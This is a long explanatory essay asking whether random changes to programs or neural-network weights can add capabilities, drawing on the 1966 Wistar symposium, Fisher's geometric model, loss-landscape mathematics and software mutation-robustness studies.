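# Can random changes to a neural network or program add capabilities, or do they only do damage?

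## The claim that outside changes can only break a system

In the study of computer systems, a perturbation is any change to a finished system's code, stored numbers or hardware. Editing a line of a working program is a perturbation, and so is a memory chip fault that turns a stored 0 into a 1. Many perturbations do harm, and many have no effect that anyone notices. People disagree about whether a perturbation can also give a system a new ability.

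Someone who thinks outside changes can only break a system might argue that a working system is a rare arrangement of interdependent parts, and that nearly every other arrangement of those parts does nothing useful. On this view, an outside change moves the system away from the few arrangements that work, or at best does no harm. It can never add a capability, because capabilities come only from the design or training that produced the system.

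Everyday experience supports much of this claim. In *The Role of Randomness in Darwinian Evolution*, the evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner (2012) remarks that a haphazard change to a toy or a machine is more likely to break it than to improve it. He expects the same of living things. A change is "random" in this sense if it happens without regard to its effect, even if some changes are more likely than others. Wagner distinguishes such changes from selection, which means testing many changed versions and keeping those that score better, or giving them more weight. Much of the argument about perturbations depends on this distinction.

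### Programs and neural networks

A program is a text of instructions for a computer, written in a formal language with exact rules about which strings of symbols are valid. A human reader skips over a misprint, but a single missing bracket can make a whole program unusable.

A neural network is also software, but nobody writes out its behaviour line by line. Its input is a set of numbers that represent, say, pieces of text or the brightness of the pixels in a picture. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, adds up the products, puts each sum through a simple fixed formula and passes the results to the next layer. The stored numbers are called weights, or parameters, and they determine which output follows from which input.

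Training sets a network's weights, usually starting from random values. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far its output is from the desired output, calculates which direction of change in each weight would shrink that error, and moves every weight a little in that direction. It repeats this with more examples, often for millions of rounds. Fine-tuning is further training after a network's main training is finished, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples.

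A large language model is a neural network, often with billions of weights, that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The text a user gives the model is called the prompt. The software normally samples at random from several likely continuations, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

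Changes to a neural network can be much smaller than changes to a program. A weight of 0.50 can become 0.51 or 0.5001, and the output will generally shift by a correspondingly small amount. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign in a program turns addition into subtraction, and there is no smaller change to make to that sign.

### The Wistar symposium

The best-known early statement of the claim comes from a dispute about evolution. At two picnics in Geneva in the summer of 1965, four mathematically minded people told two biologists that they doubted Darwin's theory. The biologists proposed a meeting, which took place at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia on 25 and 26 April 1966. *Mathematical Challenges to the Neo-Darwinian Interpretation of Evolution* (Moorhead and Kaplan, 1967) contains the talks and the debates that followed them.

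Murray Eden, a professor of electrical engineering at MIT, treated the genes of an organism as a recipe written in an abstract language. He told the meeting that "No currently existing formal language can tolerate random changes in the symbol sequences" of its sentences. He said that meaning was "almost invariably destroyed", and that only changes that obeyed the language's rules could preserve it. He also said that every attempt to make a computer learn by randomly varying a program and selecting among the variants had been "spectacularly unsuccessful", although a computer could try billions of them. He allowed that the programmers might not have been clever enough in setting up the problem.

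Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, of the University of Paris, explained in more detail why this should happen by distinguishing two kinds of closeness. Two texts are close as texts if changing a few letters turns one into the other. Two organisms, or two running programs, are close if they behave alike. One kind of closeness doesn't guarantee the other. In his example, replacing every common plant name in a botany textbook with the Latin one barely changes the content, but it changes more letters than putting a word or two of gibberish on every page.

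Random changes alter a system's text, but selection acts on its behaviour, so selection can't guide improvement unless small changes to the text often lead to small changes in behaviour. Schützenberger said that in computer programs they don't. If a program were changed at random, by letters or by blocks, he put the chance of even seeing what the new version would compute at less than 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup>, because "it just jams". To do better, he said, the machine would need a self-correcting mechanism that already contained some formulation of what computing means. Selection could not produce that mechanism, because there would be no working output to select from. Even with the mechanism, he predicted, nearly every altered program would compute something unrelated to what it had computed before.

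Taken literally, Schützenberger's figure of 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> cannot be right for small edits. A program of 10,000 characters, in an alphabet of 100 symbols, has 990,000 possible single-character substitutions. If even one of them falls in a comment (a note for human readers, which the computer ignores), the harmless share is more than one in a million. A chance of 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> is the chance of typing a particular 500-character text by hitting keys at random, which is very different from editing a working program. His talk gives no programming language, number of trials or derivation, and in the discussion he put the figure at 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> instead. Software researchers have since measured how many randomly edited programs still pass their tests, and the share is far larger. His point about the two kinds of closeness does not depend on this number.

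### The replies

Several speakers answered that the mathematicians had left out selection. Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician and guest at Geneva, said that a purely random construction was "not the problem at all". He said a proper treatment had to include how each small advantage filters the population, so that the next change starts from the survivors.

The geneticist Alex Fraser applied this to computers. In the failed experiments on machine learning, he said, a random sequence of letters either worked as a program or had no value. Living things compete, so a partial solution wins if its rivals are worse. He imagined a machine that has to produce the instruction "punch cards for input" by changing letters at random. The phrase has 21 characters, counting spaces. Using 26 letters and the space, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> strings of that length, so blind guessing is hopeless. But if a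 tester counts the correct characters and keeps every random change that raises the count, a search that starts with every character wrong takes about 2,000 changes on average. Sewall Wright, one of the founders of mathematical population genetics, made the same point in his written comments with the game of twenty questions, in which twenty yes-or-no answers pick out one object from about a million.

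Both illustrations make selection look easier than it usually is, because they assume that every step in the right direction improves the score. A half-finished computer instruction usually does nothing. Eden made a similar point in reply to Wright. He accepted that a short route through a vast space can exist, but thought the actual route was much more likely to wander and so be many powers of ten longer. He admitted that he had no estimate of its length.

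Fraser also reported that his students had simulated selection among 2<sup>30</sup> or 3<sup>30</sup> possible genetic combinations, and that the computer reached good answers surprisingly fast. Schützenberger was unimpressed. The simulations used numerical parameters, which the modellers had set up so that similar settings gave similar results. He had said in his own talk that it was no great surprise for selection to succeed in such a space, and that his objection concerned text. This concession matters more now than it did in 1966, because a neural network's weights are also numerical parameters, and small changes to them generally have small effects. Schützenberger's argument is about programs and doesn't automatically apply to networks, where some random weight changes do raise test scores.

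Speakers at the symposium also disagreed about what single changes do to proteins. The zoologist Richard Lewontin said that a very large proportion of them leave the protein working in some way, and that some only shift the conditions under which it works best. The biologist George Wald had said earlier that he had trouble finding a single change in haemoglobin that did not markedly alter its properties. The two statements are compatible, since an altered protein can still work. Lewontin added that a change that is an error in one environment may be an improvement in another. Schützenberger answered that he meant changes that leave nothing working in any environment. When he brought the conversation back to programs, the chairman, C. H. Waddington, told him that the biologists were not interested in his computers.

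In *Wistar's Views*, the evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala (1992) argued that the critics at the meeting had made two mistakes. They had forgotten that every real event has a minute probability beforehand, and they had treated natural selection as a random process. The first objection is weak when applied to computers. Some outcome always occurs, however improbable, but an engineer needs the program to do a particular job chosen in advance.

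The second reply is much stronger, and Ayala supports it with a case that can be checked in a laboratory. Eden had said that events with probabilities of 10<sup>−14</sup> to 10<sup>−16</sup> could not be studied by experiment. Ayala takes bacteria that die in the antibiotic streptomycin and cannot grow without the nutrient histidine. The chance that one cell becomes both resistant to streptomycin and able to grow without histidine is about 4 in 10<sup>16</sup>. The experimenter first adds streptomycin and lets the rare resistant cells multiply, then spreads their descendants on a medium without histidine, where only cells with the second change can grow. This produces billions of bacteria with both changes. It works because each change is an advantage by itself when the experimenter tests for it.

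None of this fully answers Schützenberger's recurring question of why small changes to a text should ever produce usable changes in behaviour. Wagner addresses a version of that question for three kinds of molecular system, including proteins and gene-regulating circuits. He argues that mutations alter these systems in structured ways that make adaptation easier, but how far programs or neural networks share this property remains open. Schützenberger's original argument has continued to circulate with little change. *Schützenberger's opposition to Darwinism* (2014), an extract from an article in the creationist *Journal of Creation*, repeats the claim that random mutations lead to degeneration and offers no new evidence from computing.

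### Three claims under one name

"Outside changes can only break a system" can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse.

The claim that outside changes can only break a system can mean that a single random change never helps. To test this, an experimenter makes many copies of a system, changes each copy once at random, and counts how many get worse, stay the same or improve. One real improvement disproves this version of the claim, but improvements may still be too rare to be useful, so the rates are more informative than a single exception.

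A bolder claim is that random changes achieve nothing even with selection, as Eden reported of the programs of his day. Testing this claim requires running whole searches, because counting the effects of single changes cannot settle it. Even if only one change in a million helps, a search may still succeed, provided that the tests can identify that change and that another improvement can be reached from it. The experimenter also has to rule out luck. Suppose that 1,000 altered copies of a network are tested on 100 questions, and that each copy has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of its other answers and of the other copies. The highest score will be about 66, even though no copy is better than the rest. The experimenter therefore has to test the winner again on held-out questions, which are questions that were not used to choose it.

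The strongest form of the claim is that even a targeted edit, meaning a change chosen by training, calculation or design to produce a particular effect, adds nothing. Neither Eden nor Schützenberger said this. Eden accepted changes that follow the rules of the language, and he said that programs written to adapt themselves sometimes work very well. The claim is false for ordinary programs, since a programmer can add a spelling checker to a finished text editor. Networks are harder to judge. Nobody can list a network's abilities by inspecting its weights, so when fine-tuning raises a model's score, a sceptic can always argue that the model already had the ability.

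Assessing that objection requires more precise terms. A gain is a higher score on a stated task, whatever the cause. A pupil whose French mark rises from 60 to 70 has made a gain, whether she learned more words or just slept better. A latent capability is an ability that the unchanged system has but does not show in ordinary use, like the fluent Portuguese of a colleague who has never had reason to speak it at work. An added capability is one that the unchanged system lacks however people prompt it or sample from it. A colleague who knew no Portuguese and speaks it after a year of lessons has gained an added capability.

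A benchmark score can show that a model improved, but not whether it gained a new ability. If the original model solves a problem once in fifty tries and the altered one solves it half the time, the gain is large, but the ability may not be new. To argue that it is new, an experimenter has to try hard to get the same result from the original model, using different prompts and many samples. Failure never quite proves that the ability was absent, but it is stronger evidence the harder the experimenter has tried.

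## What mathematics predicts about a random change

Schützenberger's objection was about text. A neural network's weights are numbers, so calculus can predict what a small random change to them does on average and how often it helps.

A loss is a number that measures how badly a network does a task, and training works by lowering it. A network with d weights, listed together as θ, has loss L(θ). A random perturbation adds to each weight an independent random number drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, called the noise scale. The whole change is σε, where ε is a list of d independent normal random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation 1.

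### The average effect

For small changes, the new loss is approximately

L(θ + σε) ≈ L(θ) + σ g·ε + (σ²/2) εᵀHε

Here g is the slope, or gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The product g·ε multiplies each slope by the matching random number and adds up the results. H is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the loss curves, meaning how the slopes change as the weights change. The last term multiplies each entry of H by the two random numbers for its row and column and adds up the results.

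Over many random changes, the slope term averages to zero, because each random number is positive as often as it is negative. In the curvature term, the product of two different random numbers also averages zero, but the square of each random number averages one, so only the entries on the table's diagonal contribute. Their sum is called the trace, tr(H), and the average change in the loss is about (σ²/2)·tr(H).

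*Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (2026) gives the same derivation for a method in which each weight has its own noise scale, and adds a bound on the approximation's error. The bound grows with the cube of the total length of the change. In a network with 7 billion weights, noise of scale 0.001 has a total length of about 84, and the cube of 84 is nearly 600,000. Unless the third derivatives are tiny, the bound is too loose to guarantee much, so whether the approximation holds for a large model has to be measured.

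At a minimum, the loss has zero slope and does not curve downwards in any direction. The trace of the Hessian is therefore zero or positive, and when it is positive, a small random change raises the loss on average. For example, a network with a single weight w and loss (w − 3)² has zero loss at w = 3. Any change to w from there raises the loss, and the average rise is σ², the variance of the change.

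This is the best mathematical support for the claim that a single random change never helps. It applies only to the loss that training has minimised, and real training usually stops near a minimum, not exactly at one. Li, Li and Zhan (2024), in *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, note that the trace of the Hessian is almost always positive during training, although some directions still curve slightly downwards. They simulated 100 random changes at each of two noise scales. At 0.001, the resulting differences in loss were centred near zero, and at 0.01, nearly all were increases.

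### The chance of an improvement

Suppose someone now scores the network on a different task, whose loss the training did not minimise. That loss will generally have a slope at the current weights, so small weight changes in some directions will lower it.

The slope term σ g·ε is then a normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The curvature term averages (σ²/2)·tr(H). If many directions share the curvature evenly, this term hardly varies from one random change to the next, for the same reason that the average of thousands of dice rolls hardly varies. It acts as a nearly fixed penalty. A change improves the loss when the slope term happens to be negative enough to outweigh the penalty, and the chance of that is about

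Φ(−σ·tr(H) / (2‖g‖))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. *Convergence rate of the (1+1)-evolution strategy on locally strongly convex functions* (2022) has a more general version of this formula. The strategy in its title is about the simplest random search there is: change one copy at random, compare it with the original, and keep the better of the two.

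For example, let ‖g‖ = 1 and tr(H) = 100. The last column of the table gives the average improvement per attempt for someone who discards every harmful change.

| Noise scale σ | Typical size of slope effect | Average penalty | Chance of improvement | Average gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 48% | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 31% | 0.0020 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.6% | 0.0001 |

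The slope effect grows in proportion to σ, but the penalty grows in proportion to σ². Very small changes therefore help about half the time, and large ones nearly always do harm. The smallest changes are not the most useful because each improvement is so slight. *The Quantum Sphere* (2026) gives the standard result that, for a round bowl in many dimensions, progress is fastest when about 27% of changes succeed. In the example, this success rate occurs at a noise scale of about 0.012.

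So a single random change can help whenever the loss is smooth and has a slope. The gain that the formula predicts need not be an added capability, though.

The assumption that curvature is spread evenly is doubtful for real networks. Li and colleagues found that most directions have almost no curvature and a few have a great deal. In the extreme case, a single direction at right angles to the slope has all 100 units of curvature. The average penalty at σ = 0.05 is then still 0.125, but the chance of improvement is about 19% instead of 0.6%, because a random change often moves only slightly in that direction. The formula therefore probably underestimates the chance that larger changes will improve networks like these.

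### Fisher's geometric model

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher reached the same result for living things in 1930. He pictured an organism as a point in space, with one axis for each trait, and the best possible organism as another point. The closer an organism is to the best point, the fitter it is. A mutation moves the organism a fixed distance r in a random direction. The organism's present position lies on a sphere centered on the best point. A mutation is beneficial if it moves the organism inside this sphere and harmful if it moves the organism outside.

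Discover's *Genetical Theory, chapter 2* gives the chance that a random change of size r is an improvement, with three traits, as ½(1 − r/D), where D is the diameter of the sphere. For a large number of traits n, *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) gives the chance as 1 − Φ(x), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, x = r√n/(2z), and z is the organism's distance from the best point.

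This is the formula from the previous section, applied to a loss equal to half the squared distance from the best point. At distance z from that point, the slope has length z, and the curvature is 1 in each of the n directions, so the trace is n. Noise of scale σ produces a change of length r ≈ σ√n. Substituting these into σ·tr(H)/(2‖g‖) gives σn/(2z), which equals r√n/(2z), and 1 − Φ(x) equals Φ(−x). *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* likewise splits the effect of a mutation into an average loss of half the mutation's squared length and a roughly normal spread around that average.

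Fisher concluded that very small random changes to an organism help nearly half the time and large ones almost never do. He compared the organism to a microscope already in focus. Moving the lenses a lot is very unlikely to sharpen the picture, but moving them much less than the operator ever would on purpose should sharpen it about half the time.

A mutation of a given size is much less likely to help when there are more traits. A mutation one tenth as long as the distance to the best point helps 31% of the time if there are 100 traits, and about three times in ten million if there are 10,000. Nichol and colleagues explain that later geneticists added the size of each improvement to Fisher's account of how often improvements occur. Motoo Kimura pointed out that a slight advantage easily disappears by chance before it spreads through a population, so mutations of intermediate size contribute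 most to adaptation. H. Allen Orr found that adaptation should typically consist of a few large steps and many smaller ones, and that it should slow at least in proportion to the number of traits.

In Fisher's model, changing an organism's environment is like scoring a network on a different task. The best point moves away from the organism, so more mutations should help, and the helpful ones should help more. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* compares influenza virus with and without the drug oseltamivir. The strongest helpful mutation had an estimated advantage of 0.288 with the drug and 0.117 without it. The average advantage of helpful mutations was 0.026 with the drug and 0.016 without it. The averages support the prediction less strongly because their margins of error just meet.

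The model's main assumptions, according to *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, are that there is one best combination of traits and that a given mutation always moves an organism in the same direction by the same amount. Neither has to hold for a network. The effect of changing a weight in an early layer can depend heavily on the weights in later layers, and many settings of the weights can work equally well.

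### Random directions and chosen ones

A network that tolerates random noise can still be very sensitive to a change in one particular direction, because random noise typically moves the weights very little in that direction. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In a network with d weights, each weight has its own axis, and these d axes are all at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of a random direction's cosines with the axes add up to 1. All the axes are equivalent, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d. For 7 billion weights, that is about 0.000012. The same holds for any other direction fixed in advance, so a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to it.

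Li and colleagues drew 100 random directions and found that their angles to the downhill direction lay between about 89.75 and 90.25 degrees. For one of their networks, which has about 395,000 weights, the theory predicts a typical deviation of 0.09 degrees from a right angle and a largest deviation among 100 draws of about a quarter of a degree. When they moved a network along the random direction closest to downhill, the loss barely fell.

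In the network with 7 billion weights, noise of scale 0.001 has a total length of 84 but moves the network only about 0.001 along any one direction fixed in advance. Somebody who knew the steepest uphill direction could put a change of length 84 entirely in that direction, moving the network about 84,000 times as far along it as the noise does. The damage from curvature also differs, because for random noise it depends on the average curvature over all directions, tr(H)/d, whereas an attacker can choose the direction that curves most.

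*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares random directions with the most harmful directions found by optimisation, using changes of equal length. Random changes barely affected benchmark scores up to some distance, while changes in the optimised directions ruined the scores even at the shortest distance tested.

Experiments with random noise therefore can't support the claim that even targeted edits add nothing. A random change is as unlikely to match the direction that reduces the loss fastest as the direction that increases it fastest. Ordinary training succeeds because it calculates a direction that reduces the loss instead of guessing one.

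### Where the smooth approximation fails

All of these formulas assume that a change can be as small as one likes and that the loss responds smoothly to it.

Benchmarks often break the second assumption, because an answer is either right or wrong. Chen and colleagues found that benchmark scores stayed constant within a region around the trained weights and collapsed outside it. In the same models, measures based on the probability assigned to the right answer changed smoothly. Most tiny changes will not alter which answers are right, so a 48% chance of lowering the loss does not mean a 48% chance of raising a benchmark score.

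Hardware faults can break the first assumption. A computer stores a weight as a sign, a fraction that holds its digits, and an exponent that sets its scale. In the common 32-bit format, changing the last binary digit of the fraction changes 0.5 by about 0.00000006. Changing the first binary digit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The slope and curvature at 0.5 don't show how the network will behave with a weight that large.

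The smallest possible change to program text is one character. *Monotonicity of fitness landscapes and mutation rate control* restates Fisher's model for strings of symbols. Distance is the number of symbols that differ, and fitness is closeness to a target string. Alex Fraser's example at the Wistar symposium, the 21-character instruction, fits this description. If all 21 characters are wrong, changing a randomly chosen character to a different random symbol has a 1 in 26 chance of bringing the text closer to the target. If only one character is wrong, the chance is 1 in 546. The odds never reach Fisher's "nearly half", which applies only to arbitrarily small changes. Even these odds depend on Fraser's generous rule of giving credit for every correct character.

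### How much information selection can supply

Another argument against random changes, which does not depend on smoothness, is that random numbers drawn without regard to a task contain no information about it. An observer can therefore learn no more about the task from a network with such numbers added to its weights than from the original network, so it is hard to see how the change could have made the network better at the task.

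A random change could still help by luck, just as a lottery ticket can win even though its number contains no information about the draw. But the argument shows that nobody can expect the noise itself to supply knowledge, and that any knowledge a search adds has to come from the tests that pick the winner.

Testing random changes can add only a limited amount of information. Suppose a computer generates N random versions of a network and keeps the one with the best score. Someone who has the list of versions needs only the winner's number, from 1 to N, to know the result. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and log₂N bits are enough to single out one item from N, so the tests add at most log₂N bits. For N = 5,000, that is about 12.3 bits, and doubling the number of versions raises the limit by only one bit.

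If the right answers to a test of 100 questions with four possible answers each follow no pattern, the answer key contains 200 bits. Choosing one of 5,000 versions of a network supplies at most about 12 bits, so one round of choosing can't give the network the whole key.

However, the limit is on how much information a change can add, not on how much it can improve performance. A text editor might contain a working spelling checker that one setting turns off. Changing that setting takes a single bit and could raise the editor's score on a spelling test from zero to nearly perfect. Similarly, 12 bits could greatly improve a network that already has most of what a task requires, but they could not supply a thousand unrelated facts that the network was never trained on.

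The bits can also add up over many rounds if each round starts from the last round's winner. With 5,000 versions per round, 100 rounds can supply up to about 1,230 bits. A method that averages many changes according to their scores, instead of keeping one winner, uses more of the test results and isn't subject to the log₂N limit. The information argument therefore sets a low limit on what a network can learn from one round of picking a winner, but it doesn't show that random changes with selection achieve nothing.

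### Chaitin's mutating programs

In at least one mathematical model, random changes and selection provably improve programs. *To a mathematical theory of evolution and biological creativity* (Gregory Chaitin, 2010) treats a program as an organism and the whole number it outputs as its fitness. A search starts with some program, applies random mutations, and keeps a mutated program only if it outputs a larger number. A mutation can be any procedure that turns one program into another. A mutation whose shortest description is n bits long has a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, so simpler mutations are more likely.

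Chaitin compares three ways to reach the largest number that any program of N bits or fewer can output. Blind search, which gains nothing from earlier successes, takes about 2<sup>N</sup> tries. A designer who picks the best mutations in the best order needs about N. Random mutation with selection takes roughly N², which is much closer to design than to blind search. For N = 20, ignoring constant factors, the three figures are about a million, 20 and 400.

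The middle result comes from mutations that build on each other. In Chaitin's proof, the program contains a fraction that must approach a certain value from below, and the closer it gets, the larger the number the program outputs. One mutation adds a half to the fraction, another a quarter, another an eighth, and so on. The k-th of these has a short description, so it turns up about once every k tries. The first N arrive in order after about 1 + 2 + … + N tries, or roughly N²/2.

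If a mutation pushes the fraction past its target, the program runs forever without outputting anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can determine in every case whether a program will eventually stop, so Chaitin assumes an oracle, an imaginary device that can. His model uses the oracle to decide which of two programs is fitter and to discard mutations that never finish producing a new program. He considers the first use legitimate but calls the second "questionable". He also notes that each use of the oracle yields only one bit, so the program's accumulated knowledge comes from the oracle's answers, much as it comes from the test scores in a search among N versions.

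The model therefore refutes the claim that selection can never make random changes to programs productive, but only under favourable conditions. Schützenberger objected that a randomly altered program "just jams", and Chaitin's oracle removes every program that jams forever. A real experiment can use a time limit instead, but this also rejects some programs that are merely slow. The model also allows powerful mutations, since each can be a program that analyses the old program and calculates something from it before writing the new one. In an earlier version, mutations only changed, inserted or deleted neighbouring bits, which is much closer to a random typing error. For that version, Chaitin could not show that random mutation does any better than blind search.

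## Single random edits to program code

Chaitin's mutating programs exist only in a proof, but Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made random edits to real programs in *Software Mutational Robustness*. They used 22 programs, with over 150,000 lines of code and 23,151 tests in total. Fourteen were production software, such as the search tool grep and the web server lighttpd, four were standard research benchmarks, and four were short sorting programs. Each test runs a program on a chosen input and checks what it does. An edit is neutral if the edited program, called a neutral variant, still passes all its tests.

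The researchers used three kinds of edit. "Delete" removes a randomly chosen statement, which can be a single step or a whole loop with everything inside it. "Copy" inserts a duplicate of a statement somewhere else, and "swap" exchanges two statements. They applied these edits to the C source code and, separately, to the assembly code, which is the elementary instructions that a compiler produces from the source. For each program and each kind of edit, they made at least 200 variants, each containing one edit. They edited only code that the tests run, because a change anywhere else would pass them automatically.

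On average, 36.8% of the edits were neutral. The figures for individual programs ranged from 21.2% to 90.4%, with the highest for the assembly code of an image-processing program. Seven of the production programs have exactly the same source-code result, 33.3%, but independent measurements on samples of this size would rarely agree so closely. The average is therefore less certain than its decimal place suggests.

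Even so, the result is very far from Schützenberger's "just jams". For bubble sort, one of the four sorting programs, 84.8% of the variants passed a test that checked only whether they compiled and ran without crashing. Only about a quarter passed tests that checked the sorted list. So most edits to this program left it running but made it produce wrong answers. The result doesn't test Eden's remark about random changes of symbols, because these edits move whole statements, so each piece remains valid code. Changing letters at random would usually produce something that the compiler rejects.

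### How code can change while its output does not

Quicksort, another of the sorting programs, picks one item from a list, moves smaller items to its left and larger ones to its right, and then sorts the two parts separately by the same method. Its last two statements sort the left part and then the right part. If an edit swaps these statements, the computer sorts the right part first, but the finished list is the same because sorting one part doesn't affect the other.

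Schulte and colleagues examined 35 neutral variants of bubble sort by hand and judged that all of them sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing between the numbers, ten changed internal values without affecting the result, and six did some unnecessary work. At least 29 of the 35 behaved differently from the original, rather than just being written differently.

Harmless edits can also accumulate. The researchers took a sorting program of 175 assembly lines, edited it at random, kept 100 versions that passed the tests, and edited those again. After 250 rounds they had 100 working versions, each 250 edits away from the original. The share of neutral edits rose, partly because the programs filled up with useless instructions. The share still rose slightly when the researchers banned versions longer than the original.

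### What a surviving edit means

Software engineers have long run similar experiments, known as mutation testing, but to find out how good a program's tests are. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) describes the procedure. The tester makes many copies of the program, called mutants, puts one small fault in each, and counts how many the tests detect, or "kill". Suppose a shop's program charges for delivery on orders under £50, and a mutant charges on orders of £50 or less. If the tests don't detect this mutant, none of them checks an order of exactly £50.

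To a mutation tester, a surviving mutant usually reveals a gap in the tests. The exception is an equivalent mutant, which gives the same output as the original program for every possible input, so no test could detect it. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) still treats equivalent mutants as noise in grading tests.

Schulte and colleagues argue that this leaves out a third possibility, a mutant that behaves differently but is still correct. One program might find the smallest of three numbers by comparing them, and another might sort them and take the first. A test that accepted only one of these would reject a correct program. A test that rejected the bubble sort variants with different spacing would enforce a layout that wasn't required.

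Equivalent mutants alone probably don't explain the 36.8%. Schulte and colleagues reviewed four earlier mutation-testing studies in which 6% to 10% of mutants were equivalent, although those studies used other kinds of edit. The remaining neutral variants must be either correct alternatives or broken programs that the tests failed to catch, and the 36.8% does not distinguish between them.

### How much damage weak tests hide

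If tests check only part of what a program should do, an edit can break the untested parts without anyone noticing. Schulte and colleagues compared programs with very different tests to see how much this mattered.

| Programs | Share of statements that the tests run | Average share of neutral edits | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sorting programs | 100% | 26.7% | 21.2% |
| 4 research benchmarks, with 1,608 to 13,494 tests each | 82–96% | 29.8% | 21.2% |
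| 14 production programs | 38% on average | 43.7% | 22.1% |

The sorting programs are the best evidence that many edits are harmless, because their tests run every instruction and a correct result is easy to define. More than a quarter of the edits to them were still neutral. The higher figure for production software suggests that weaker tests miss some damage, though production programs also differ from sorting programs in other ways.

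Schulte and colleagues conclude that the share of neutral edits does not depend strongly on the tests. The assembly code of the audio encoder oggenc is a large exception in their data, with 22.1% of edits neutral under one set of 10 tests and 72.3% under another set of 40. This may be partly because they edited only code that the tests run, so changing the tests also changed which code they edited.

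Later work gives the objection more support. Du, Palepu and Jones (2024) found in *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* that simple additions to the tests could detect up to 84% of the surviving mutants in the programs they studied. If the same held for the production programs in the table, the share of edits that survived would fall from 44% to about 7%. This is a rough illustration, because 84% was the maximum and the two studies made different kinds of edit. Detecting a mutant also doesn't prove that it is faulty, as the bubble sort variants show.

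Harrand, Allier and colleagues (2019), in *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants*, repeated the experiment on six widely used Java libraries, which are collections of code for use in other programs. They made 180,207 variants by adding, deleting or replacing statements at random. Of these, 98,225 compiled and 23,445 passed all the tests. They compare the neutral share of the compiled variants, 23.9%, with the 33.9% that Schulte and colleagues found for C source code. But the C figure counts variants that did not compile as failures. Counted that way, 13% of the Java variants were neutral. Harrand and colleagues suggest that fewer changes are neutral in Java because it has stricter rules about which kinds of data can go where.

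Among variants that compiled, 52% of additions were neutral, compared with 22% of deletions and 15% of replacements. Many additions did nothing, such as blocks of code whose condition was never true or assignments whose value was overwritten a few lines later.

The number of tests that ran a statement explained only about 0.2% of the variation in whether edits there were neutral. This seems to count against the objection that edits look neutral because the tests are weak, though a test can run a statement without checking what it does. In one variant of Gson, a Google library that converts data to and from text, an edit removed nearly everything from a method that puts data types into a form suitable for storage. The variant still passed all 624 tests that used the method. Harrand and colleagues call the lost function optional, but the program would be broken for a user who needed it. The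 researchers also inspected dozens of neutral variants by hand, and most of the ones they judged faulty had an edit in code that only one test ran.

### Why errors disappear inside a program

A test can catch a fault only if several conditions are met. *Killing Stubborn Mutants with Symbolic Execution* (2020) lists three: the altered code must run, it must change the program's internal state, and that difference must reach the output. The test must then check the part of the output that is wrong.

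William Langdon and his colleagues have focused on the third stage. Many operations discard information. For example, the test "is x greater than 100?" gives the same answer for 150 and 151, so if an earlier fault turned 150 into 151, the error disappears at that step. The more such steps lie between a fault and the output, the more likely the error is to disappear. In *Dissipative Polynomials* (2021), Langdon, Petke and Clark conclude that changes deep inside software typically have no visible effect, even with many tests. Langdon calls this failed disruption propagation.

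He has studied it mainly in genetic programming, where a computer produces programs by repeated random change and selection. These programs are often deeply nested formulas, and ordinary software may behave differently. In *Ripples of a Mutation*, Du, Palepu and Jones (2024) tracked more than 43,000 mutations through 1.1 million test runs. When a mutation had changed the program's internal state, the difference often lasted until the end of the run, but the test did not always fail. A significant share of the mutations that passed the tests had left differences that a more thorough check would have caught, so many errors in their programs had gone undetected rather than vanished.

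In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) avoided the problem of weak tests by choosing ten Java programs, 42 to 568 lines long, whose whole answer they could check. They left the code unchanged and altered one value, once, while the program was running. In one experiment they added 1 to an integer, and in another they switched a "true" to "false" or the reverse. They tried these changes at every possible place and moment for a fixed set of inputs, which took 2,917,701 runs. The final answer was still correct in 67.76% of the runs.

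Adding 1 left between 29% and 94% of runs correct, depending on the program. The lowest figure was for MD5, which turns a text into a short code and is designed so that a small change to the text scrambles the whole code. The highest was for a program that finds edges in pictures, where averaging over neighbouring pixels can smooth out a small error. Switching true and false did more damage, leaving 37% of runs correct on average and fewer than 1% in three of the ten programs.

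Danglot and colleagues found several reasons for the recoveries. Quicksort works whichever item it picks to divide the list, so moving that choice by one place never made the result wrong. A program that solves equations by repeatedly improving a guess usually needed only more rounds to reach the answer after a disturbance. Reserving one memory slot too many was harmless in several programs, but reserving one too few in some of the same places always caused a failure.

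Some of the apparent recoveries depended on the inputs, because even a perfect check of the answer misses a fault that none of the inputs exposes. In MD5, skipping several rounds of one loop had no effect on texts of 100 characters but gave a wrong answer for a text of 10,000 characters. The researchers warn that their percentages may be too high for this reason.

### Edits that repaired a bug

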